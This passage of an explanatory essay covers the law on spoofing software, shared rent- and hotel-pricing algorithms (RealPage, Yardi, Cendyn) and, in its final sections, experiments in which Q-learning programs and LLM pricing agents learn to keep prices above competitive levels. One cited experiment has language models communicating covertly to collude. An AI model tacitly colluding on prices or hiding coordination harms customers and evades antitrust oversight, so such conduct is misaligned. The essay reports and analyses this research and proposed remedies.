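In 2011 Sarao approached a different programmer, Jitesh Thakkar, whose small Chicago company, Edge Financial Technologies, built custom trading software. Sarao wanted a function that would keep his orders at the "back of the book". On this exchange, orders at the same price form a queue, and those that arrived first trade first. A trader who reduces the size of an order keeps his place, but if he increases it, the exchange moves the order to the back of the queue.

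The function exploited this rule. Suppose Sarao offers 300 contracts. When another trader adds more than ten contracts at the same price, the program cuts Sarao's order to 299. When the next such order arrives, the program raises Sarao's back to 300, and the exchange moves it behind everybody else's. The *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2018) quotes Thakkar's notes on the design, which include the line "keep changing it between 299 or 300". The software could also cancel an order as soon as anyone filled part of it.

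In some ways this design is more incriminating than Coscia's. A place near the front of the queue is valuable to anyone who wants to trade, so it is hard to see why an honest trader would pay for software that repeatedly gave it up. Edge's contract with Sarao stated that "he doesn't want to be hit" on certain orders, meaning he did not want other traders to fill them.

Thakkar was the first non-trader the Justice Department prosecuted for a spoofing-based crime, according to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019). He was charged with conspiracy and aiding and abetting, so the government had to connect him to Sarao's plan. Sarao testified that he was confident Thakkar knew enough about trading to realise what the program was for. But he conceded that they had never agreed to "spoof the market", and that he alone decided when to place and cancel orders and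 whether to use the back-of-the-book function. Thakkar argued that he was not a trader and had passed Sarao's specifications to his employees without knowing of any criminal purpose. His company earned about $24,000 for the work and no share of Sarao's profits.

The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy during the trial because there was no evidence of an agreement. The jury deadlocked on the other charges, with ten of twelve jurors favouring acquittal, and the government then dropped the case, as the same firm reported in *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019).

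The back-of-the-book function was strong evidence against Sarao because he had thought of it, knew why he wanted it and switched it on. It proved only that Thakkar knew what the function did. The government also had to prove that he knew Sarao would use it to spoof, and that he meant to help. This arguably required only a small further inference, since the contract recorded that Sarao didn't want the orders filled and, according to LaBerta, Thakkar had sat on a CFTC subcommittee on automated and high-frequency trading. Nobody knows exactly why most of the jurors favoured acquittal, but the trial suggests that a programmer isn't obviously guilty just because he wrote an unusual feature to order.

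The charges against Thakkar are also hard to reconcile with the government's treatment of Park, Coscia's programmer. Prosecutors in the Thakkar case explained that Park had not been aware of any plan to do wrong. Yet Park had heard Coscia call the orders a decoy, which describes the software's purpose more plainly than anything Sarao is known to have written to Thakkar. The clearest message in Sarao's case, the email about spoofing the market, went to the earlier programmer.

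The CFTC had more success in a civil suit. In a *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2020), the court found that Edge had written the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof. It based this finding on what Edge's employees had learned, including at an online meeting where Sarao placed practice orders and explained how he wanted the software to cancel them. Under agency law, a company ordinarily acquires knowledge through its employees. According to Rosen (2020), Edge was to pay $72,600, and the CFTC dropped its claims against Thakkar himself. The finding deserves limited weight because Edge neither admitted nor denied it and the evidence was not tested at trial.

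### The European rule on misleading orders

European law can punish the same trading without proof of intent. Under article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, an order amounts to market manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price. The definition does not mention intent. The person who placed the order has a defence if they show that they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators have accepted. The article expressly covers cancelled orders and algorithmic trading.

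A European regulator with a case like Coscia's could focus on the size of the large orders, how briefly they lasted and how the price responded. It would not need Park's testimony, because regulators can impose fines without proving intent. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise serious manipulation only if it is intentional, so a prosecutor relying on that offence must still prove intent.

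Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had fined Coscia $903,176 in 2013, under older British law, for a form of manipulation called layering. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) concluded that he had acted deliberately, and its newsletter *Market Watch* (2013) described his algorithm as "purposefully aiming to induce other market participants to trade". The FCA thus drew much the same inference from the program's design as the American court did four years later.

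A trader's state of mind still matters somewhat under the European test. Suppose a firm bids for 500 contracts, hears bad news and withdraws the bid within a second. The bid gave a true signal, because the firm was willing to buy when it placed it. So whether an order is misleading depends partly on whether anyone was willing to trade on it. But a regulator can judge that from the pattern of orders, without tracing a plan to a particular person. This matters most when a trading system learns to place and cancel large orders because doing so is profitable. There might then be no written cancellation rules like Coscia's, and no person who asked for a decoy.

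## Shared pricing software: how courts infer an agreement between competitors

Intent in a spoofing case depends on one trader's plan, but in a price-fixing case it depends mostly on whether competitors had a common understanding about prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. A firm that raises its prices on its own does not violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

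Shared pricing software makes it harder to tell whether competitors have agreed on prices. Hundreds of landlords can set rents with one company's program without ever speaking to each other. If their rents then rise together, they may have agreed through the program, or the program may have caused the rise without any agreement.

### Parallel conduct, plus factors and hubs

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price by five cents, and an hour later the other does the same. Each owner can see the other's sign and may have worked out that a price war would hurt them both. Antitrust lawyers call this parallel conduct. It is lawful even if the owners follow each other deliberately, because they have not agreed to anything. If they had agreed on the increase by telephone beforehand, they would have committed a crime.

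Drivers pay the same price whether the competitors agreed on it or each chose it separately, so courts look for "plus factors", further facts that make an agreement the more likely explanation. Typical examples are contacts between the competitors, a shared motive to conspire, and conduct that would hurt a firm unless its competitors did the same.

The Supreme Court inferred an agreement between competitors in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A manager of Texas cinemas wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they make other cinemas charge a minimum price for later showings of their films. Each letter named all eight distributors as recipients, and they largely complied. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan with each other. The Court held that knowing the plan called for joint action and taking part in it was enough.

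In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, a company at the centre, the hub, deals separately with several competitors, the spokes, who also have an understanding among themselves. Lawyers call that understanding the rim. Without the rim, the competitors only have separate contracts with the same company.

Whether there is a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves, also affects how strictly a court treats the case. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal per se, so a court condemns it without examining its effects or the parties' intentions. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires evidence that the agreement substantially harmed competition. When competitors share pricing software, the vendor is the hub, and the parties mostly argue about whether there is a rim.

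### Poster sellers who agreed first

The easiest case is when people agree and then write software to carry out the agreement. In April 2015 the Justice Department charged David Topkins, a former executive of an online poster business, with fixing poster prices on Amazon's marketplace. According to the charge in *United States v. Topkins*, he and rival sellers discussed prices, agreed to coordinate them and adopted pricing algorithms for that purpose. Topkins wrote code that made his company's software follow the agreement. He agreed to plead guilty and pay a $20,000 fine.

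The sellers' discussions were the meeting of minds that a price-fixing conspiracy requires. The code was evidence of what they had agreed, much as Coscia's cancellation rules were evidence of his plan. But prosecutors did not strictly need it, because a price-fixing conspiracy is complete once the parties agree, even if they never carry it out.

Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, made a similar agreement not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to it. Britain's competition authority fined Trod £163,371 in 2016. GB eye was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

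### A message to Lithuanian travel agencies

In *Eturas* (2016), the plan to limit discounts came from the software company. Lithuanian travel agencies used a common online booking system called E-TURAS. In August 2009, the director of Eturas, the company that ran it, emailed several agencies to ask whether they favoured cutting their online discounts from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Two days later, Eturas announced a 3 per cent limit through the system's internal messaging. It then changed the software to reduce larger discounts automatically. Agencies could still offer customers larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

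Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had broken competition law. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message. The EU Court of Justice had to decide whether the agencies had taken part in a "concerted practice", which is looser cooperation than an agreement, in which firms knowingly avoid the risks of competing. EU law prohibits both.

The court held that an agency which knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the plan unless it showed that it had objected publicly, reported the plan to the authorities or regularly given discounts above the limit. But the presumption of innocence prevented a court from concluding that an agency knew of the message merely because Eturas had sent it. There had to be other objective and consistent evidence, and the agency had to have a chance to answer it.

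Knowledge of a common plan, followed by silence and continued use of the system, therefore stood in for a meeting of minds. Nobody had to prove that the agencies had spoken to each other. The reasoning is close to *Interstate Circuit*, since the notice showed each agency what its competitors were being asked to accept. It is also stricter about knowledge than some rules of contract law, under which a notice can take effect even if nobody reads it. This stricter standard seems right in a case that could end in fines.

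Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court concluded the case in May 2016 and cleared agencies when there was too little evidence that they knew about the message. The courts in these rulings did not have to decide whether an agency knows about such a message if its own software agent processes it and no employee sees it.

### Landlords who gave RealPage their data

RealPage is the largest US provider of rent-setting software for ordinary apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, collected confidential data from landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, and used it to recommend rents to those landlords' competitors. Rules called "guardrails" could override the model in ways that tended to push rents up. The department also alleged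 that competing landlords discussed pricing strategies at meetings about the software.

*Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) recounts that renters began suing RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators in late 2022. They alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In December 2023, Judge Waverly Crenshaw in Tennessee allowed the main case to proceed. According to Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage's Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit*, the "most persuasive evidence" in his view was that landlords had given RealPage private and commercially sensitive data.

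A landlord normally hides its vacancies and signed rents from competitors, who could use them to win its tenants. Giving the data to a company that advises those competitors makes more sense if the landlord expects them to do the same and to compete less fiercely as a result, which is why it counts as a plus factor. But a landlord might also accept the risk simply because better forecasts were worth it, without any understanding with competitors about rents.

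The renters did not point to any commitment by the landlords to charge what the software recommended. Crenshaw chose the rule of reason partly because they had not alleged that RealPage or the landlords "can enforce acceptance of price recommendations", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. He was also reluctant to condemn a new business practice outright before economists had studied it.

A year later, Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle disagreed with him in *Duffy v. Yardi*, which concerns another maker of rental software. Tenants alleged that ten landlords had agreed to share nonpublic information with Yardi to set rents above the competitive level. Lasnik held that these allegations were enough for a per se case, according to Morgan Lewis (2024). In March 2026 the court dismissed the claims against landlords from outside Washington state (Monterose 2026, *Non-Wash. Landlords Escape Yardi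 Rent-Fixing Case*).

Yardi did better in a California state case, *Mach v. Yardi*, where the parties first investigated how the software used its customers' data. In October 2025 the judge ruled for the defendants without a trial, making it the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach that stage. The ruling relied on evidence Yardi had produced (Inside Class Actions, 2025). Yardi (2025) says the court confirmed that its program "by design cannot" use one client's confidential prices to make recommendations for another.

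The two Yardi cases went differently largely because they were at different stages. Lasnik had to assume that the tenants' factual claims were true, while the California judge could look at evidence. The software's design helped the defendants in the California case because it left out what would have made an agreement between landlords most plausible. In the spoofing cases, by contrast, a program's design helped to convict the person who had commissioned it.

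### The RealPage settlements

The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. It alleged that landlords had made two kinds of agreement that violated section 1, one with RealPage to share sensitive information and another to use its software to align their prices. To support the second claim, the department cited evidence that RealPage and landlords knew what the software was designed to do. They had talked of "a rising tide" lifting all ships to explain how it would move the landlords' rents with the market.

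RealPage and the department announced a settlement on 24 November 2025. The main terms, which the department explains in the *Competitive Impact Statement* and lists in a Justice Department press release, are these:

- When the software calculates a rent, it generally cannot use confidential data from competing landlords. There are narrow exceptions, for instance for a new building that has too little history of its own.
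- RealPage can train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease.
- The current models cannot estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent. A landlord who wants the software to accept rents automatically must set the conditions for that individually.
- Any limit on how far rents can move must apply equally to increases and decreases.
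- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential data, and it cannot discuss pricing strategies or trends based on such data at its meetings.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and RealPage must help the government in its case against the remaining landlords.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's antitrust settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

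The settlement stops RealPage from using rivals' current data and binds nobody in other industries, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* goes too far in saying it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". But the critic has a point, since competing landlords can still take advice from one company whose models learned from all their older leases. The settlement may also make a future conspiracy harder to prove, because it removes the data sharing that Crenshaw found most persuasive.

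The government has dealt with some of the landlords separately. The court entered a judgment covering Greystar, a large property manager, in March 2026. In July, the Justice Department filed a proposed judgment against another manager, Willow Bridge. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) would bar Willow Bridge from agreeing "expressly or tacitly" with other owners or managers to use a particular pricing product. This term directly addresses the alleged agreement among competitors, whereas most of RealPage's terms concern data and software features.

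LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for $7 million, and a judge approved the deal in June 2026 (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). A group of states has argued that the federal settlement does not end their claims against RealPage (Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

The renters' lawsuit has produced much more money. By October 2025, 26 defendants had agreed to pay $141.8 million, in amounts from $550,000 to $50 million, according to the law firm Freshfields. On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000. People who rented an affected apartment between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim a share until 29 January 2027.

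Robins Kaplan, which represents the renters, states in *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* that the case continues against other defendants, although Strupp's headline describes it as wrapped up. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, so after four years no court has decided whether the landlords had a common understanding.

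### Las Vegas hotels that bought the same software

In the case with the least agreement between people, hotel guests sued the owners of several Las Vegas hotels and Cendyn, which supplied all of them with a pricing program called GuestRev. Each hotel gave the program its own prices and occupancy, and the program recommended room rates at least once a day. It could also use competitors' public prices. Hotels could put it on "autopilot", which sent its prices straight into their systems. Cendyn advertised that hotels accepted 90 per cent of the program's recommendations.

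The guests first alleged that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the program and follow its advice. The trial judge found too little to support this. The hotels had adopted the software over about ten years, Caesars in 2004 and two others by 2014, which hardly suggests a coordinated plan. The guests dropped this claim on appeal and relied on the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, which they said had together raised prices.

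In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025). Judge Carlos Bea's opinion held that the contracts did not restrain competition in hotel rooms. They required Cendyn to supply software and each hotel to pay for it, but left every hotel free to set its own prices. The guests also could not combine the contracts to establish a restraint that none of them contained individually.

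The guests had shown that the hotels used the same adviser and that prices rose, but they had no surviving claim that the hotels had a common understanding. They also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Bea wrote in a footnote that such sharing might have changed the analysis.

The ruling has limits. Bea emphasised that hotels would break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a program's advice, even if the advice was not binding. He also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives someone else binding control of its prices. The American Antitrust Institute, a research and advocacy group, unsuccessfully asked the court to rehear the case. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear it (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). By refusing, the Court ended the case but did not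 endorse Bea's reasoning.

### Does each user decide independently?

Defendants in these cases usually argue that each user makes its own decisions. A landlord or hotel buys the software because it works, and then chooses whether to accept each price. Bea supported the first part of this argument with the example of a market research firm that tells several hotels that their guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all then charge extra for late check-out, but each would still have good reason to compete for guests. If a company couldn't use the same advisers as its rivals, it might have to settle for worse ones.

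Arnold & Porter (2025) summarise two replies from the US antitrust agencies. One is that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm for their starting prices even if their final prices differ. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association on similar grounds in 1960. Its members had used a price list as an agreed starting point, and it did not matter that they often sold for less. This is a good answer to landlords who stress that they could reject a recommendation, but it does not show that competitors agreed on the starting point, which is why Bea thought the car dealers' case did not help the hotel guests.

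The agencies also argue in reply that competitors can form that agreement through a vendor, if the vendor invites them to act together and they accept by signing up for the software. *Interstate Circuit* supports this if each competitor knows the plan and knows that the vendor has invited the others. A vendor would make such an invitation by promising landlords that the program will raise rents across a city if enough of them join, but not by promising to forecast demand. The vendor's marketing, and what its customers said when they signed up, may therefore be better evidence of an agreement than the prices.

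The market research example is also limited because a research firm tells hotels about their guests and leaves the pricing to them, whereas a pricing program gives each competitor a recommended price. If a hotel knows that its rivals accept nearly all the program's recommendations, it has less reason to fear that they will undercut it. But under current law, that knowledge alone probably amounts to no more than deliberate parallel conduct.

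Automatic acceptance weakens the claim that users decide each price. A landlord who switches it on makes one decision and may not look at another rent for months. The law of electronic contracts would trace the landlord's intention to that decision, and a court in a price-fixing case could sensibly do the same. The court would then ask what the landlord knew about the program and its other users when he switched it on, and what he learned while it was running.

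### The New York and California laws

Two large states have changed their laws to make such cases easier to bring. New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, applies only to rented homes. It covers programs that perform a "coordinating function", which means they collect information such as rents, occupancy or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, process it, and recommend rents or other lease terms. Training an algorithm on the information counts as processing it.

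Under the New York law, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the advice of such a program counts as having made an unlawful agreement not to compete. A company that knowingly or recklessly facilitates such an agreement by supplying the program is also liable.

This removes the need to prove a common understanding between landlords. Proof that a landlord used the program is required instead, so he could not escape liability by showing that he had never thought about his competitors. The law also lowers the required state of mind to recklessness, so a landlord who chose not to ask where the recommendations came from would risk liability.

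The New York law also covers more than the federal RealPage settlement. Its definition includes historical data and does not distinguish between confidential and public information. A program trained on year-old leases from several landlords could comply with the settlement and still perform a coordinating function under New York law. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it restricts speech. That argument has some force where a program only analyses public rents, but less where landlords supply the data to get recommendations based on each other's records.

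California's law came into force on 1 January 2026 and covers every industry. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence prices or other terms. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, but this adds little because a plaintiff must still prove the conspiracy. It also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. Under that rule, a plaintiff must prove coercion but not an agreement between competitors.

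The more important change may be procedural. In an ordinary federal case, a complaint that describes parallel conduct must include enough other facts to suggest an agreement, and judges often dismiss it if independent decisions explain the facts equally well. A plaintiff suing under California's antitrust law now needs only to make an agreement plausible, and does not have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

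California has therefore made it easier to start a case, but the plaintiff must still prove an agreement to win. The change might have helped guests like those in Las Vegas obtain the hotels' emails and Cendyn's sales material. It would not have helped the tenants in *Mach*, who lost after the judge had seen how the program worked. California's definition also covers only an algorithm that several people use, so it excludes competitors whose separate programs reach high prices without any agreement.

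## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without an agreement

Competing sellers can use separate pricing programs that receive nothing from each other except displayed prices, without the vendor, pooled data or message that connects users of shared pricing software. Experiments since 2020 have found that such programs can learn to hold prices well above the competitive level without being told to. Existing law is least suited to this form of algorithmic collusion, because there may be no person who planned it or even knows about it.

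### How two programs learn to stop undercutting each other

Suppose two petrol stations, A and B, can each charge either a high or a low price every day. Each station's daily profit depends in the same way on its own price and its rival's.

| | B charges the high price | B charges the low price |
|---|---|---|
| A charges the high price | $1,000 | $200 |
| A charges the low price | $1,400 | $600 |

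On any single day, A makes $400 more by charging the low price, whatever B does. If the stations competed only once, each would charge the low price and make $600. Economists call this the competitive outcome, because neither seller could do better if it alone changed its price.

But the stations compete every day. Suppose B's program always charges what A charged the day before. If A cuts its price for one day, it makes $1,400 that day but only $200 the next, when it has returned to the high price and B is charging the low one. Its two-day total is $1,600, compared with $2,000 if it had never cut. If A instead keeps its price low, it makes $1,400 on the first day and $600 a day after that, so from the third day its total is lower than if it had never cut. A's best choice against this rival is to keep its price high.

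Nobody has to write the rule that B follows, because a program can learn something like it by trial and error. A simple method called Q-learning uses a table with an entry for every price the program could charge after every combination of yesterday's prices. Each entry estimates the total future profit from that choice. After each day, the program updates the entry it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (today's profit + δ × best estimate for tomorrow)

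The learning rate, α, sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor, δ, sets how much a dollar tomorrow is worth compared with a dollar today. If δ is 0.95 and B copies A's last price, A's estimate for keeping the price high approaches 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $20,000. Its estimate for cutting the price once and then returning approaches 1,400 + 0.95 × 200 + 0.95² × 20,000, or $19,640. A picks the option with the larger estimate, so it keeps the price high. If δ were below 0.5, the estimate for cutting would be larger.

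Two programs can reach this position together in roughly these steps:

1. Both choose prices mostly at random and record the profits. Cutting the price looks attractive because it pays well on the day.
2. Random trials sometimes bring both prices up at once, and the profits on those days raise the estimates for charging the high price.
3. One program starts to answer low prices with low prices and high prices with high ones. The other's estimates for cutting fall, because they now include the bad days that follow a cut.
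4. The random trials become rarer, and each program settles on a strategy that works well against the other's.

There is no general proof that two Q-learning programs will settle on any stable behaviour, because each one keeps changing the market in which the other is learning. Researchers have to run the programs to find out whether they settle.

### The simulation that started the debate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a large-scale test of whether pricing programs learn to keep prices high without an agreement. In the main experiment, two Q-learning programs sold similar but not identical products to simulated customers. Each could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, which is the price a single owner of both firms would set. The programs stored only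 the previous period's prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and ended a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Depending on the settings, they gained between 70 and 90 per cent of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, and 85 per cent in the experiment that the researchers studied most closely. Competitive firms in this market already earn about two-thirds of the monopoly profit, because some customers prefer one product to the other, so the programs in that experiment earned roughly 95 per cent of the monopoly profit in total.

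To test whether the programs were punishing price cuts or had simply learned badly, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. When the starting price was 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. Programs with no memory, which could not punish a price cut, priced close to the competitive level.

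The main practical doubt was speed, because with typical settings the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if prices changed every few minutes. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their programs in simulations first. Adding competitors reduced the effect but did not remove it. The programs achieved 85 per cent of the possible gain with two sellers, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four.

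### Margins at German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms seldom disclose what pricing software they use. The best-known study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. The study had no record of which stations had adopted the software, so it looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Because a station might have adopted the software in response to changes already under way in its local market, the study used adoption at headquarters level to predict adoption by individual stations.

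In a 2020 version of the study by Assad and colleagues, margins in areas with two stations did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent if both did. Pump prices would have risen by much less, since they are mostly fuel cost and tax. In a 2021 version, margins rose only for stations with local competitors. This is the most telling result, because software that merely predicted demand better should also have raised margins at a station with no competitors.

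The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, though Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say only that it "may have softened competition". Margins can't show how this happened. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, as in the simulation, or they may have matched price cuts so quickly that stations gained little by cutting.

### Language models and the wording of a prompt

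Language models such as those behind ChatGPT remove much of the doubt about speed, because they can set prices without special training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents into almost the same simulated market. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a program. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

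The researchers compared two sets of instructions that differed only in their last few lines. In the first, they told the agent that it "should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to try risky or aggressive prices and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs with each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the second version and were substantially higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly level of 1.92. Profits with the first version were close to a monopolist's.

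A seller could easily have written either version without thinking about competitors. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that lower prices usually sell more, so the second did not work by telling them something new. An instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones also had unexpected effects. It should have made price cuts more attractive, but prices stayed almost the same and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

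Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents' notes affected their prices. They reset finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and reran the next period. Prices rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by nearly the same amount. These effects are modest, but they show that the notes influenced the agents' pricing decisions rather than only describing them.

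In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test of the first instructions with GPT-5.2, a model released two months earlier. It charged 1.79 on average, which was less extreme than GPT-4's pricing but still well above the competitive level. It made a little under half of the possible gain in profit.

### Replications and challenges in 2026

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first instructions, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent exceeded the monopoly price. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level. The wording mattered as much as before, but this model kept prices high only with the first instructions.

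A more serious challenge is that these experiments mostly matched a program against a copy of itself. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested sellers that differed in patience, meaning the weight their instructions gave to future profit, and in how much they could see of their competitor's past prices. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level.

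| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion parameters) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% | 57% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% | 36% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% | 42% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% | −29% |

Prices also fell as the number of sellers rose. With DeepSeek-R1, they were 36 per cent above the competitive level for three patient sellers, 11 per cent for four and 3 per cent for five. An agent facing a Q-learning program also stayed fairly close to competitive prices. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one came to follow the larger one's price.

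The paper's title fits the DeepSeek results better than the GPT-5-mini results. Differences between the sellers lowered GPT-5-mini's prices, but a 36 or 42 per cent increase would still cost customers a lot. The exact figures are uncertain because each GPT-5-mini condition had only five runs, but they give little reason to expect ordinary differences between firms to solve the problem.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, challenge the idea that learning programs in general tend towards high prices. They used a more competitive market, in which products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. They paired seven standard learning methods in all 28 combinations, and after ten million periods, prices in 25 of the pairings were near the competitive level. Q-learning was not one of the seven, so this does not refute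 the 2020 simulation, but it suggests that prices depend heavily on the learning method.

Language-model agents that set a price every period and received the full history, including the competitor's prices, kept prices high when competing against copies of themselves. When agents received only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 periods, prices gradually fell to the competitive level. In further tests, hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history lowered prices most, while changing the form of the agent's answer had little effect.

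Sellers also have an ordinary reason to adopt such agents. The agents that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' combined profit against four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them. A firm might therefore buy the software to compete harder, and prices might rise only when its competitors bought similar software.

### Why a cartel's prices are not a cartel

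Economists use "collusion" for a pattern of rewards and punishments that keeps prices above the competitive level, and Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in their 2020 simulation. Cartel law, however, requires an agreement, or at least some knowing cooperation. Calvano and colleagues write that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action".

The legal methods described so far do not solve this problem. Attributing each program's prices to its seller shows only lawful parallel conduct, and there may be no employee whose guilty intent could be imputed to the seller. Even if a court followed Chopra and White and counted the program's knowledge as the seller's, the seller would know only that price cuts lead to price wars, which a human manager may lawfully know and act on.

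Inferring intent from the program's design works no better. Michael Coscia had asked for a program that would act as a decoy, whereas the sellers in these experiments asked only for long-run profit, which every business may pursue. Fish and colleagues describe a cautious merchant who asks the model whether it will lead him to collude. When they tried this, GPT-4's answer was no. Several merchants could receive the same answer, rely on it in good faith, and still end up charging high prices together.

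The legal position might change if the programs could message each other. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude. A court could read such messages much as it reads the messages that form an electronic contract. It would still have to decide whether a seller who never saw them had joined a conspiracy, and a finding that the seller had would be hard to accept in a criminal case.

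### Proposals to change the law

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed that the law should prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, whatever their users intended. Punishing a competitor's price cuts is the obvious property to prohibit, but firms also lower prices in response to each other's cuts in ordinary competition, and a ban that discouraged this would hurt customers. A narrower rule could cover programs that respond to a small cut with a much larger one and then raise prices again, as the programs in the 2020 simulation did. That pattern is harder to explain as competition, though a regulator would still have to find it in a language model that has no written pricing rule.

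A rule about the data these programs receive would be easier to check. The experiments suggest that programs keep prices high more easily when they have a detailed history of competitors' prices, so the law could restrict that input. But shops also use public prices to undercut their competitors. The RealPage settlement avoided this problem because the data it restricted was confidential.

Regulators could also test pricing programs before firms use them or during an investigation. Calvano and colleagues point out that an agency can demand a program and run it in a simulation of the industry, which it could never do with a human manager. However, when they took programs that had learned to keep prices high and matched them with new partners, the gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then rose again as the programs adapted. A short test against an unfamiliar rival could therefore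 pass a program that would keep prices high in its real market. Bichler and colleagues add that examining the model and its prompt is not enough, because the result also depends on what data the agent receives and how often it sets prices. A useful test would need the whole system and preferably the competitors' systems, which a regulator might be able to obtain but a single firm could not.

A much cheaper remedy would be to require firms to tell language models not to collude. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, this instruction cut the prices set by two patient GPT-5-mini agents from 57 per cent above the competitive level to 29 per cent below it. But in Garra's test with DeepSeek-V3.1, a warning reduced high prices without eliminating them. Keppo and colleagues also doubt that regulators could verify what firms put in their prompts, and a firm that profits from high prices has little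 reason to include the warning.

Another approach would make it unlawful to adopt a program, or keep using it, while knowing that it holds prices up by punishing competitors' price cuts. The wrongful act would then occur when a person makes a decision. The Singapore judges reasoned similarly when they took into account what a trader learned while his program was running. The main objection is that firms could avoid liability by not finding out what their programs do, so some proposals would require only recklessness. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official whose speech Fish and colleagues quote, has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is sensible advice about supervising software, but poor supervision does not amount to an agreement with a competitor.

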